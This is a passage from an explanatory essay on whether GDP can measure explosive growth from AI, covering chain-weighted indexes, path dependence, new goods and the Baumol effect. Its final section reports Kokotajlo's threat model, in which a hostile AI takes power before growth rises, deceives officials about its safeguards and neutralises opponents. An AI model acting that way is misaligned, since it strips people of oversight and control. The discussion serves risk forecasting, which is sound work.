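They do if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. In that case a utility function $U$ exists that doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles. Its values then have a concrete meaning, because an economy with three times the $U$ of another is exactly as good for its people as having three times as much of everything. Trammell shows in a few lines that chain-weighted growth equals the growth of this function. Write $x_i$ for the quantity of good $i$, $g_i$ for its growth rate and $U_i$ for its marginal utility. Then:

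$$g = \frac{\sum_i p_i x_i g_i}{\sum_j p_j x_j} = \frac{\sum_i U_i x_i g_i}{\sum_j U_j x_j} = \frac{dU/dt}{U}$$

The first expression is the familiar average of growth rates, weighted by spending shares. The rest takes three steps:

- Prices are proportional to marginal utilities, so $U_i$ can replace $p_i$ above and below the line.
- The product $x_i g_i$ is the speed at which the quantity of good $i$ is changing. Multiplying it by $U_i$ and adding over all goods gives the speed at which $U$ is changing.
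- The sum below the line equals $U$ itself. This is Euler's theorem, and it follows from the fact that raising every quantity by 1% raises $U$ by exactly 1%.

A single $U$ can stand for the whole economy because people with the same homothetic tastes all buy the same mixture of goods.

$U$ depends only on the quantities people have now, so how the economy reached them doesn't affect it. The example in which brass always takes half of spending fits this case, with $U = \sqrt{\text{apples} \times \text{brass}}$. When brass goes from 3 units to 30, $U$ rises from 3 to 9.49, the same 3.16-fold growth as before.

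Even in this well-behaved economy, output grows 5.5-fold at the old prices and only 1.8-fold at the new ones, but chaining still gives the correct answer, 3.16-fold. Wentworth's table and Whelan's figures for 1998 therefore show that one distant year's prices are a bad way to compare two economies, but they don't show on their own that the economies are incomparable. That stronger claim depends on whether real tastes are close enough to homothetic.

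Few economists think tastes are homothetic, meaning that at fixed prices people divide their spending among goods in the same proportions at every income. The classic treatment is a 1974 article by Paul Samuelson and S. Swamy, reviewed in Hillinger's *A General Theory of Price and Quantity Aggregation and Welfare Measurement* (2002). Samuelson and Swamy proved that under homothetic tastes, an index chained over infinitely short steps does not depend on the path, and the Fisher index closely approximates the true one. They also showed that the Fisher index is not guaranteed to be this close when tastes are not homothetic. They called homotheticity a "Santa Claus hypothesis" and warned readers not to be charmed by the elegance of the results that follow from it.

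### When the route matters

The last step of the derivation fails if tastes are not homothetic. For a single consumer, the numerator still equals the rate at which utility changes, so measured growth is positive whenever utility is rising. But the denominator no longer equals $U$, so the same improvement can raise GDP by a different percentage depending on what the consumer already has.

To test how large the effect could be, the physicist Ali Hosseiny imagined three countries that produce bread and a luxurious service in *Violation of Invariance of Measurement for GDP Growth Rate and Its Consequences* (2015). People need a minimum amount of bread, and once they have it they care more about the service. The countries start out identical and are identical again after a century, with 19 times as much of both products, but they grow in different patterns along the way. From annual measurements,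 one country records 31-fold growth, or about 3.5% a year, and another records 8-fold growth, or about 2.1% a year. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) reports a nearly identical range, 2% to 3.5%, for three countries with the same beginning and end.

A simpler economy of the same kind shows where the gap comes from. Suppose everyone needs one unit of bread to survive, and utility is the amount of bread above that minimum multiplied by the amount of services:

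$$U = (b-1)\,s$$

With these tastes, the share of spending that goes to services is $(b-1)/(2b-1)$. It depends only on how well fed people are. At the start each person has 1.25 units of bread and spends 17% of their money on services. At the end each has ten times as much bread and ten times as many services, and spends 48% on services. With chaining over very short steps, the results for three routes are:

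| Route | Effect of more bread | Effect of more services | Total measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread first, then services | 4.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 12.1-fold |
| Services first, then bread | 4.0-fold | 1.5-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Both in step | – | – | 10-fold |

Bread has the same effect in the first two routes because its share passes through the same values in both. A tenfold rise in services raises output much more once people are well fed. It multiplies output by 10^0.48, or about 3, when services have a 48% share, but only by 10^0.17, or about 1.5, when they have a 17% share.

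Chained output can rise even if the economy returns to where it began. If the economy gained the bread, then the services, then lost the bread and then the services, every quantity would be back at its starting level, but chained output would be 2.05 times as high. After ten such cycles it would be about 1,300 times as high. A fixed-price index would show no growth over a cycle, because it depends only on the quantities and the chosen prices. When both quantities rise tenfold, it shows tenfold growth whatever the base year.

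Differences between people can cause path dependence too. If some people prefer bread and others prefer services, transferring income from one group to the other changes the spending shares, even though nobody's tastes have changed. A good that becomes plentiful just after the transfer will therefore add a different amount to GDP than it would have just before.

The problem already arises in international statistics. Statisticians can compare two countries' output by valuing it at common prices. To update the comparison some years later, they can either apply each country's own growth rate to the old figures or make a new comparison at common prices. Hosseiny notes that the two methods have produced large inconsistencies, including a substantial downward revision of China's GDP.

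Hosseiny goes further and argues that the steady growth of about 2% a year in US output per person is mainly an artefact of measurement. The toy economies cannot establish this, because they show only that strange results are possible when the sequence of growth is chosen freely. Real economies have never experienced anything like a tenfold rise in services before any rise in bread. Baqaee and Burstein (2023), in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, give a better idea of the size of the error in practice. They find that, by their preferred measure, the long-run drag from slowly improving industries matters twice as much for welfare if spending shifted because of changes in tastes or income rather than prices. An error of that size matters a great deal when economists compare 1.5% growth with 2%, but it is far too small to conceal a change from 3% to 30%.

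### What the theorem implies for very fast growth

Path dependence comes from how much an economy's prices and quantities change, not how fast. If two economies pass through the same sequence of prices and quantities, one in a year and the other in a century, chaining over very short steps gives both the same total growth. A fast-growing economy is harder to compare with its own recent past only because its prices and quantities change more each year, and people may then divide their spending quite differently.

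Without common, homothetic tastes, some routes will give conflicting answers, but the theorem does not imply that every pair of likely routes will, or that the results will always be far off. Trammell points to later work by Bellaïche (2010) on combinations of tastes and technology that also rule out path dependence. The obvious case is an economy in which every quantity grows in the same proportion.

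If bread and services in the bread economy each grow 1,000-fold instead of tenfold, measured growth is about 1,290-fold when bread grows first and about 129-fold when services grow first. The gap between the two routes widens from a factor of two to a factor of ten. But the lower figure is still seven doublings, compared with ten for the higher one. If this growth took a year, the economy would have doubled every seven and a half weeks by the lower figure and every five weeks by the higher. Here the defenders of broad comparisons are right, even though the preferences violate the theorem's assumptions and the two routes are as different as the example allows.

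They are right because both goods grow 1,000-fold. Chained growth could still stay low if people spent nearly all their money on goods that hardly grew. The theorem cannot show which of these cases automation would resemble, because that depends on what people would want to buy when most things are cheap.

Economists have tried to do without the theorem's assumptions. Hillinger recommends the Törnqvist index, which weights each good's proportional growth by the average of its spending shares at the beginning and end of a step. For Wentworth's apples and brass, it gives 1.96-fold growth, close to the 1.95 from a smooth path. Hillinger argues that the index works for tastes that are not homothetic and performs better than the Fisher index in a numerical example. But Hillinger considers chaining essential for long series, and a chained Törnqvist index still depends on the route the economy takes.

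Another approach drops chaining and measures welfare directly. Baqaee and Burstein (2021), in their presentation slides *Welfare and Output with Taste Shocks and Income Effects*, ask how much more income people would have needed at the start to be as well off as they are at the end. The answer does not depend on the route the economy took. In the tenfold version of the bread economy, a person facing the starting prices would need 7.8 times the starting income to be as well off as at the end. The comparison can also be made at the final prices, where the final income is 11.6 times the smallest income that would leave a person as well off as at the start. With homothetic tastes the two numbers would be equal.

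The result of the welfare approach therefore depends on whose prices one adopts rather than on the route, though the range of results in this example is narrower. The approach also requires much more information than ordinary GDP, because the economist has to know what people would choose in situations they have never faced, such as living in an economy a thousand times richer than today's.

### Old prices and a car that runs on caviar

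Wentworth instead suggests that a forecaster in 2021 who wants to know how crazy the future will look should value future output at 2021 prices. In the same way, valuing today's output at 1960 prices shows how crazy today would look to someone from 1960. This method avoids path dependence, but Wentworth adds that neither old nor recent prices measure how much better life has become.

The weakness of valuing today's output at old prices is that those prices reflect how scarce goods used to be. In 1960 a rich businessman might have paid the price of a hundred houses for one smartphone. But nobody could have sold a hundred million smartphones at that price, because the whole country did not own enough to pay for them. Multiplying today's quantity by the price of the first unit therefore gives a total that nobody would have paid at any date.

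Trammell gives a counterexample. Suppose that next year someone learns to make caviar very cheaply and someone else builds a car that runs on it. GDP measured at this year's prices might rise enormously, but the world would not look radically different, because people would be driving much as before.

Valuing consumption at the old prices could be badly misleading. In an invented example, a household spends $100,000 a year, including $2,000 on petrol, and buys no caviar, which costs $2,000 a kilogram. The price of caviar then falls to $2 a kilogram, and the household replaces its petrol with 1,000 kilograms of caviar a year, still spending $2,000. The caviar alone is worth $2 million at the old prices, so the household's real consumption has risen 21-fold by that measure but is unchanged at the new prices.

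Trammell makes the same objection by imagining that the oceans turn into orange juice. Valued at an earlier year's prices, the juice would be worth an astronomical sum. People would have free orange juice, but the economy would not have exploded in any meaningful sense. Trammell tentatively suggests that chain-weighted GDP is a better guide to how fast the world would seem to be changing, provided that people divide their attention among goods roughly as they divide their spending.

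Chaining measures growth accurately in the caviar car example only if the steps are short. While the price is falling, hardly anyone buys caviar for fuel. When it reaches $2, each household swaps $2,000 of petrol for $2,000 of caviar, and measured growth is close to zero. But if the whole change happened between two annual measurements, the Fisher index would be the geometric mean of 21 and 1, which is growth of about 4.6-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu's requirement that statisticians measure output often enough is therefore an important part of their definition of explosive growth. An economy that doubled every month would double 12 times between annual figures, and a yearly index could show explosive growth when households had only changed fuel, while a weekly index would show almost none.

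## The case that new goods separate GDP from technological progress

Trammell's main complaint about GDP is that technology brings goods that nobody could buy before, and such a good can permanently lower measured growth, even if everyone welcomes it. More frequent measurement would solve the problem of the car that runs on caviar, but not this one. Trammell concludes that technology could advance far faster than it does today without real GDP growth changing much.

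### Comparing possible futures

GDP is a good guide to prosperity in three kinds of comparison, and Trammell accepts all of them. In any given year, people in high-GDP countries usually live better than people in low-GDP ones. Within one country, people usually live better in the years of a decade when GDP is higher. Over the long run, they also usually live better in the decades and centuries when GDP is higher.

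Forecasters, however, compare possible futures of the same world. Trammell imagines someone answering a phone call from 2046 to find out which of two technology paths the world has followed. Trammell thinks this person should often hope to hear that it was the path with slower GDP growth.

Suppose, as a deliberately extreme example, that the quantity of food grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 2.5%, haircuts by about 1.7%, and so on, so that the *n*th good grows by (5/*n*)% a year. The only uncertainty is how many of these goods people will invent. Spending gradually moves to the slowest-growing good, so an economy that stops at food grows by 5% a year for ever, while one that reaches the tenth good ends up growing by 0.5%. Each extra good makes people better off but lowers long-run GDP growth.

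But all three familiar correlations hold within each of these worlds. Countries with higher GDP can afford more of whatever goods exist. If a bad harvest or a recession cuts all production by 10% every other year, people are better off in the years with higher GDP. In the long run, GDP and the number of goods both rise. Economists in such a world would find that GDP tracked prosperity very well, because they could not observe the worlds where people had invented something else.

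### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, work through a version with only two goods. Jones is the growth economist Chad Jones of Stanford. People at first have only food, and later somebody invents string quartets. Total utility is the utility from food plus the utility from quartets, and each good's contribution has a ceiling, because even unlimited apples on a given day are only so enjoyable. In Trammell's notation, the utility from consuming $c$ units of good $i$ is:

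$$u_i(c) = \bar u_i + \frac{(c+\bar c_i)^{1-\theta}}{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta > 1$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the ceiling, $\theta$ controls how quickly people tire of the good, and the constant $\bar c_i$ makes the utility of consuming nothing equal zero. With $\theta = 2$ and a ceiling of 1, the formula becomes simply

$$u(c) = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

One unit then gives half of the possible utility and nine units give 90% of it.

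Food grows by 5% a year and quartets by 1%. In the simple case, the marginal utility of a good is $1/(1+c)^2$, which is close to $1/c^2$ once people have plenty of it. Prices are proportional to marginal utilities, so spending on the good, its price times its quantity, is roughly proportional to $1/c$. The faster a good's quantity grows, the less people spend on it relative to the other good. If spending starts out evenly split between plentiful food and plentiful quartets, the economy develops like this:

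| Years later | Quartets' spending share | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.1% |

Over that century, food increases 132-fold but chained output rises only 5.3-fold. Without quartets, people would have the same food, and measured output would rise 132-fold.

The arrival of quartets doesn't produce a burst of growth that makes up for this. Their quantity grows at an infinite percentage rate when it first rises from zero, but their share of spending is then close to zero. If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall even further. The economy would then have the same food as one that had never had quartets but a lower real GDP, which is another case of path dependence.

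GDP could be defended on the grounds that it measures production and was never meant to measure well-being. Trammell and Jones reply that a world with infinitely more GDP would still not be the better one. It is also doubtful that GDP measures production well here, because the economy with quartets can make everything the other economy can, and quartets as well, yet its measured output ends up at about a twenty-fifth of the other's.

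### Why better price data would not help

Economists have long worried that statisticians undercount new goods. If a new good goes on sale for much less than some people would have paid, those buyers gain a benefit that never enters the accounts. Trammell's argument does not depend on this error. Quartets start at a quantity of zero and spread gradually, so a continuously measured index would count every purchase at the right price. Growth would still fall towards 1%.

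In the recorded talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell explains the difference with an imaginary society whose only consumption good is the horse. Any natural measure of consumption doubles when the number of horses doubles, so it can grow without limit. The benefit people get from horses is limited, and Trammell thinks the limit is below the living standard of a middle-class American today. That American's consumption would therefore have to be "more than infinite" on the horse economy's scale.

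The talk considers the economist William Nordhaus's remedy for products with truly new features, which is to estimate how much income people would need without the product to be as well off as they are with it. This works for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, because two old loaves would do as well, but it fails when the product raises the limit on how good life can be, because then no income would be high enough. Trammell and Jones give the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836, when no amount of money could buy an effective antibiotic.

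### Full automation with a new good

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, applies the argument to machines that can do all work. People get utility from two goods:

$$U = \ln x_1 + x_2$$

Each extra unit of good 1 is worth less than the one before, while every unit of good 2 is worth the same. At the start only good 1 exists, and its quantity grows by 2% a year, so GDP does too. When each person has one unit of good 1, a technological advance automates all existing production and makes good 2 possible.

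For the next 14 years, productivity in making both goods grows by 30% a year, compounded continuously. People already have as much of good 1 as they want at the going price, so all the extra capacity goes into good 2. By year 14 they have about 66 units of it and still one unit of good 1. After that, productivity grows only in good 1, by 100% a year. People buy more of good 1 every year, but its price falls in proportion, so its share of spending stays at 1/67.

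| Period | Good 1's spending share | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 100% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | falls from 100% to 1.5% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 1.5% | 100% ÷ 67 = 1.5% |

Measured growth therefore ends up lower than before automation, even though machines do all the work and output of the original good is growing fifty times as fast. Without good 2, measured growth would have been 100% a year from year 14, but people would have been much worse off.

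The example is weaker evidence against GDP as a measure than the final growth rate suggests. Real output rises 67-fold in the first 14 years, so anyone following the figures would see the transformation as it happened. Growth slows only afterwards, and it stays slow only if good 1 doesn't accelerate much further. Measured growth would reach 30% again if the quantity of good 1 grew by about 2,000% a year. Trammell notes that if the utility from good 1 had a ceiling, measured growth would instead fall to zero, however fast good 1 grew.

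### A model in which every good becomes free

Trammell's essay of August 2026 goes further, with a model in which the quantity of every good explodes but measured growth never changes. The model has an endless line of goods, numbered continuously from $n = 0$ upwards. Each can add at most one unit of utility:

$$U = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - e^{-x_n}\right) dn$$

Here $x_n$ is the quantity of good $n$. Productivity in making good $n$ at time $t$ is:

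$$A_{nt} = \frac{1}{n-t} \quad \text{if } n > t, \qquad A_{nt} = \infty \quad \text{if } n \le t$$

Good 10, for example, has a productivity of 1/10 at time 0, 1 at time 9 and 10 at time 9.9. At time 10 it becomes free, and everyone can have as much of it as they like. Its productivity growth is hyperbolic, meaning that productivity becomes infinite at a finite date.

What matters about a good is how much time remains before it becomes free, which is $i = n - t$. This is also its price, because price is the inverse of productivity. Each person spends a total of ¼, an amount Trammell chose to keep the arithmetic simple. Measured growth then follows in four steps:

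- **Quantities.** Marginal utility, $e^{-x}$, is again proportional to price, $i$. With a budget of ¼ the two are equal, so people buy $x = -\ln i$ of each good. If $i$ is 1 or more, the good is too expensive and nobody buys any.
- **Spending shares.** Price times quantity is $-i\ln i$. Dividing by the budget of ¼ gives a spending share of $-4i\ln i$.
- **Growth rates.** As time passes, $i$ falls by one a year, so the quantity $-\ln i$ rises by $1/i$ a year. Dividing this by the quantity itself gives a growth rate of $-1/(i\ln i)$.
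- **Total growth.** Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding over all the goods that people pay for gives:

$$g = \int_0^1 \left(-4i\ln i\right)\left(-\frac{1}{i\ln i}\right) di = \int_0^1 4\, di = 4$$

Measured growth is therefore 400% a year at every date. The logarithms cancel because a good's share is high exactly when its growth is slow:

| Years until free ($i$) | Quantity bought | Spending share per unit of $i$ | Growth per year | Share × growth |
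|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.379 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.386 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.368 | 1.000 | 1.472 | 272% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.921 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.184 | 2,171% | 400% |

The goods form a continuous line, so the spending shares are per unit of $i$. For example, goods with $i$ between 0.45 and 0.55 together take about 14% of spending.

Trammell compares the goods to books. Anyone online can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, so its quantity has already exploded. If people read only old stories, the growth rate of every good they consumed would have exploded too. But readers spend their money on new books, which are scarce at first, and by the time a new book is as abundant as the *Canterbury Tales*, they have moved on to the next one.

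Readers in this world become steadily better off. Their utility is $t + \tfrac{1}{2}$, with $t$ coming from the free goods and ½ from the goods people still pay for. Trammell points out that the growth rate would also be constant if productivity grew extremely fast without ever becoming infinite, since the share of the older goods would still shrink as their growth accelerated. The result therefore doesn't depend on free goods dropping out of the calculation when their quantity becomes infinite.

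The 400% figure results only from the assumption that a good becomes free one year after its first sale. If that took 200 years, the figure would be 2% a year, and if machines then cut the time to two years, measured growth would jump to 200% a year. The model therefore shows that growth can stay constant despite an explosion in every good, but it does not show that growth would stay the same if technological progress as a whole sped up.

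Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since families became smaller. World output used to grow mainly because there were more people, each needing roughly the same food and clothing, but since then it has grown mainly because each person has had new kinds of goods. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell said that a good's share of spending typically follows a hump. The share is almost zero while the good is expensive, rises as the good gets cheaper and people buy much more of it, and falls once they have nearly enough. Trammell cites research by the economist James Bessen that found this pattern in several important categories of goods, but told the interviewer that it still needed more careful measurement.

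### A steady flow of new goods

The economist Ryo Horii reached a similar theory while working on a different puzzle. Standard growth models explain steady GDP growth by assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods rises exponentially. This requires past research to help new research by exactly the right amount, which studies of actual industries do not support. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023) shows that measured GDP can grow exponentially even if nothing else does. For this to happen, new goods must keep arriving, each good must become cheaper relative to newer ones, and spending on very old goods must stay limited.

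Horii's simplest example is an economy that produces medicines and introduces a new one each period. A medicine costs 2 when it is new, and people buy one unit. In the next period it costs 1, and they buy two. After that, free generic versions appear, and people use three.

| Medicine | Price now | Quantity in the last period | Quantity now |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| One period old | 1 | 1 | 2 |
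| Two periods old | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Older | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At current prices, output is worth 2 + 2 = 4, while the previous period's output would be worth 1. Real GDP has therefore grown by 300%, and it will grow by 300% in every later period. Yet the number of medicines rises by only one each time, and nobody takes more than three units of any medicine.

In the general version, $p(\tau)$ and $x(\tau)$ are the price and quantity of a good that has been on sale for $\tau$ years, and $T$ is the age at which it leaves the market. Prices are scaled so that the newest good always costs the same. Long-run growth is then:

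$$g = \frac{-\int_0^T x(\tau)\, p'(\tau)\, d\tau}{\int_0^T p(\tau)\, x(\tau)\, d\tau}$$

The numerator adds up what buyers save as a good gets cheaper over its life, and the denominator is everything they spend on it. Growth is positive and steady as long as both totals are positive and finite.

Horii then builds a full model with researchers, firms and consumers, in which measured growth settles at:

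$$g = \beta\,\frac{\psi - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

- $\beta$ is how fast productivity improves for a brand-new good.
- $\psi$ measures how much past improvements to a good help with further ones. It is below 1, so improvement slows as the good ages.
- $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

In one simulation, Horii sets $\beta$ at 4% a year, $\psi$ at 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.8, which gives growth of 2% a year, close to the long-run American rate.

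The formula does not include the number of new goods. If researchers become 10% more productive, the economy eventually gets 10% more new goods every year, but measured growth rises only for a while and then returns to its old rate. This is because the extra goods enlarge the existing economy, so each year's additions come to be no bigger in proportion to it than before.

If machines invented ten times as many goods but each one improved at today's pace, measured growth in Horii's model would eventually return to 2%. If each good also improved ten times as fast, growth would be 20%. Trammell's hyperbolic model gives a similar result. In both models, measured growth depends on how quickly a typical new good becomes cheap, and automation could make an economy far more inventive without changing that speed much.

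In Horii's model, as in the horse economy, measured growth understates the improvement in people's lives because GDP leaves out part of the benefit of each new good. With the values above, in less than 200 years the economy would offer a life that no amount of money could have bought at the start. Horii asks readers whether they would agree to live 200 years ago in return for unlimited money.

Growth can also occur without progress. Horii considers consumers who lose interest in a product because it is no longer new, as with fashion. Measured GDP can then grow steadily while utility stays the same. Advertising that draws people to newer products raises measured growth too, even if the products' appeal is an illusion.

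Horii is nevertheless more favourable to GDP than Trammell. Horii considers GDP growth meaningful because, over a short time, it captures an important part of the gain in well-being. Trammell compares futures with different inventions, and a measure that is roughly right for each small step towards one future may still rank two futures in the wrong order.

### Is this only the Baumol effect?

The economist William Baumol observed that spending tends to shift towards goods whose production improves slowly, which holds back total growth. In a comment on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel objected that the example was an ordinary case of this Baumol effect and had little to do with automation or invention.

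Riedel showed this by changing the model so that both goods are available from the beginning. Productivity grows quickly for good 1 and slowly for good 2. At first people spend everything on good 1, because they don't yet want good 2 at its price. Once they have enough of good 1, they start buying good 2, and measured growth falls towards good 2's slower rate. The slowdown results entirely from people's tastes, since no new good has been invented.

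GDP growth could slow even if automation sped up productivity growth. Suppose productivity grows by 5% a year for good 1 and 1% for good 2, and automation triples both rates just as people lose interest in good 1. GDP growth would still fall from 5% to 3%, the new rate for good 2. But Riedel saw no particular reason for the faster productivity growth and the change in tastes to coincide. Past technologies could just as easily have exposed such a change in tastes, so the past should be a reasonable guide to how automation would affect growth.

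Trammell called the effect "basically Baumol", and Trammell and Jones use Baumol's name for their quartets example. But Trammell's models let machines do everything from the start, a case Trammell called "Baumol after full automation" in the interview with Epoch AI. People usually bring up the Baumol effect to argue that a few jobs would always need human workers and would hold back the rest of the economy. Believers in explosive growth reply that machines will eventually do those jobs too. That reply doesn't answer Trammell's argument, which already assumes they can.

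Trammell also argued that the timing would not be a coincidence, because the advances that automate existing work would probably change which goods people invent, and new goods make tastes matter in a new way. Trammell agreed that growth would reliably rise a great deal if machines only did what people would have done anyway, but faster.

### Are the examples rigged?

The examples assume that the quantities of later inventions grow more slowly than those of earlier ones. Trammell admits that this assumption may look rigged, since semiconductors are a recent invention and their quantity has grown much faster than that of live music.

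One reason to expect slower growth is that research has to cover more goods. If a fixed number of researchers divide their time equally among $n$ goods, and progress on each is proportional to the effort it receives, productivity in each good grows by (5/$n$)% a year. This is the pattern in the list of food, quartets and haircuts. Some growth models use this mechanism to explain why growth has not accelerated even though the number of researchers has increased greatly.

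However, automation would also multiply the number of researchers. If that number grew as fast as the number of goods, each good would still improve by 5% a year and measured growth would not fall. Trammell's argument therefore holds only if automation speeds up the introduction of new goods more than it increases research effort. This is possible, but the examples don't show that it would happen.

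Trammell's other reason is learning by doing, in which producers get better at making something by making more of it. A new good is expensive, so producers make little of it and learn slowly. They can expand production of an established good more quickly because it is past the prototype stage. This reason would still apply in an automated economy, at least to products that take many steps to build. But it applies only to the early part of a good's life, and slower growth in that period does not have to be low. In the hyperbolic model, even the slowest-growing good increases by 272% a year.

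### Would people need odd preferences?

Riedel objected more broadly that slow growth after full automation would imply something strange about what people want. If even some people had ambitions with no limit, such as exploring other galaxies or building planet-sized computers, spending would shift towards those ambitions as everything else became cheap. Growth would stay fast until it reached physical limits.

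The ceilings on individual goods in Trammell's examples do not rule this out, because total utility can still rise forever as new goods arrive. The outcome depends on whether the goods people want next are hard to multiply. Planet-sized computers might be easy for self-copying machines to produce in quantity. Trammell's example of a difficult good is an advanced product made with tiny robots. Developing it would take many successive steps, and no quantity of older goods could replace it.

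Trammell also questions how much anyone can know about preferences at such levels of wealth. Trammell argues that 25 years of growth at 30% would open a bigger gap than the one between bare subsistence and a middle-class life today, and nobody has observed how people that rich would choose between more of the old goods and some of the new ones. A shift towards slow-growing goods at any point in that period could hold measured growth down. By the same reasoning, the new goods might multiply faster than the old ones and push measured growth up.

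Trammell largely agrees with the critics about the likely size of the effect. Trammell writes in the 2025 post that new goods are not a very strong reason to expect slow GDP growth after full automation. Trammell told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if new goods kept growth as low as today's indefinitely, but thought it more plausible that they could hold measured growth down for a time while the world was already changing remarkably.

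## The case that GDP is the wrong signal to watch

Even if the earlier problems with adding up output were solved, GDP could rise too late to show how far AI had advanced. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues this in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. The essay discusses forecasts of AI timelines (how soon very advanced AI will arrive) and takeoff speed (how quickly AI will go from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one). Forecasters often define both in terms of economic growth, as in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

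### The point of no return

Kokotajlo thinks these forecasts should be about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. They would probably lose it gradually, not on a single day. Kokotajlo considers it reasonably likely that this loss will happen before world output starts growing noticeably faster than usual, but accepts that it could happen at the same time or years later.

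The argument is that faster growth and the point of no return would each come some time after AI gains the necessary abilities. Suppose AI gains the ability to speed up growth in 2030, but businesses take until 2036 to adopt it widely. If AI gains the ability to seize power in 2033 and succeeds within a year, the point of no return comes in 2034, two years before growth picks up. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to show that they require similar abilities and have similar delays.

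Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the economy might respond to AI more slowly than politics or war. To speed up the whole economy, AI would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people do. But a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to control a political faction. New products also take time to test and build factories for, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not need to take power openly if it could persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid.

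An obvious objection is that AI has many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth would speed up only once AI had automated an unusually large fraction of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that by then AI might well have at least one way to cause a point of no return. This reply makes the order uncertain, but it gives no strong reason to expect the point of no return before the extra growth.

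Kokotajlo's precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse this. World output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth really picked up only around 1850. In comments on a forum copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a critic disputed that growth was still ordinary in 1700. The reply was that output first seemed to be taking off in 1700, and the point of no return had already passed. The equivalent on a modern timescale would be US output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7, with observers suspecting a new era only at the end of those 22 years.

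Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is far from perfect. It shows that power can shift decisively before output does, but in that case one group of people gained power over others, and the shift took centuries.

### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

One of Kokotajlo's main targets is a test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and Christiano predicts that it will. Doubling in one year requires growth of 100%, and doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by today's standards.

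The test has advantages. Governments publish the figures, so people who disagree about AI can agree in advance on what would prove them wrong. A company can rig a demonstration or train a system to do well on a particular exam, but it would struggle to fake a doubling of world output. GDP also covers every sector, so nobody has to guess which industry AI will change first. And a breakthrough counts only to the extent that buyers pay for its results.

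Christiano's prediction assumes that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that this version will already be very valuable. History gives the prediction some support. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But those exceptions fall around the rise of farming, which Hanson's model also treats as abrupt, and a shift to machine labour might be another such change.

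The test can also give a misleading picture of technological progress. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have little effect on total output until just before it became transformative. A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100, the totals are:

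| Year | AI output triples every year | AI output grows tenfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 100 |
| 3 | 133 | 101 |
| 4 | 200 | 113 |
| 5 | 400 | 225 |

AI output grows at a steady rate in both columns. When it triples each year, total output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in year 5, so takeoff counts as slow. When AI output grows tenfold each year, total output rises by only 13% in the first four years before doubling in the fifth, so takeoff counts as fast. Whether takeoff counts as slow or fast depends on how quickly AI output grows, with a threshold at roughly a tripling each year, and not on whether there was a sudden breakthrough.

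In a debate published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that slightly worse AI would have a slightly smaller effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until a superintelligent system killed everyone, in which case the statistics would never record a takeoff. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field, with poor coding assistants giving way to slightly better ones. He also expected enormous investment long before machines took over AI research.

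Kokotajlo's complaint is that the test could give the wrong answer about the things that matter. Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slow if people had smaller failures to learn from before the point of no return, if many different AI systems and projects existed, and if the risks already alarmed the public. Two invented scenarios show how this could diverge from the growth test:

- **Plenty of warning, sudden growth.** AI products alarm everyone for years, but businesses take so long to adopt them that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. The test calls this takeoff fast.
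- **Little warning, gradual growth.** A government project builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It neutralises its opponents quickly but is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The test calls this takeoff slow.

Kokotajlo's alternative definition is closer to what people worried about AI want to know, but it is much harder to apply because there is no official measure of public alarm. Kokotajlo also suggests watching the market value of leading AI companies, which can rise in anticipation of future products. But Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that the values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on the supply of housing or steel.

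GDP is also a poor early warning because a four-year doubling can be confirmed only once it is complete, after output has grown by about 19% a year for four years. The test is more useful for settling arguments afterwards than for warning people in time to act.

### Why abilities can outrun output

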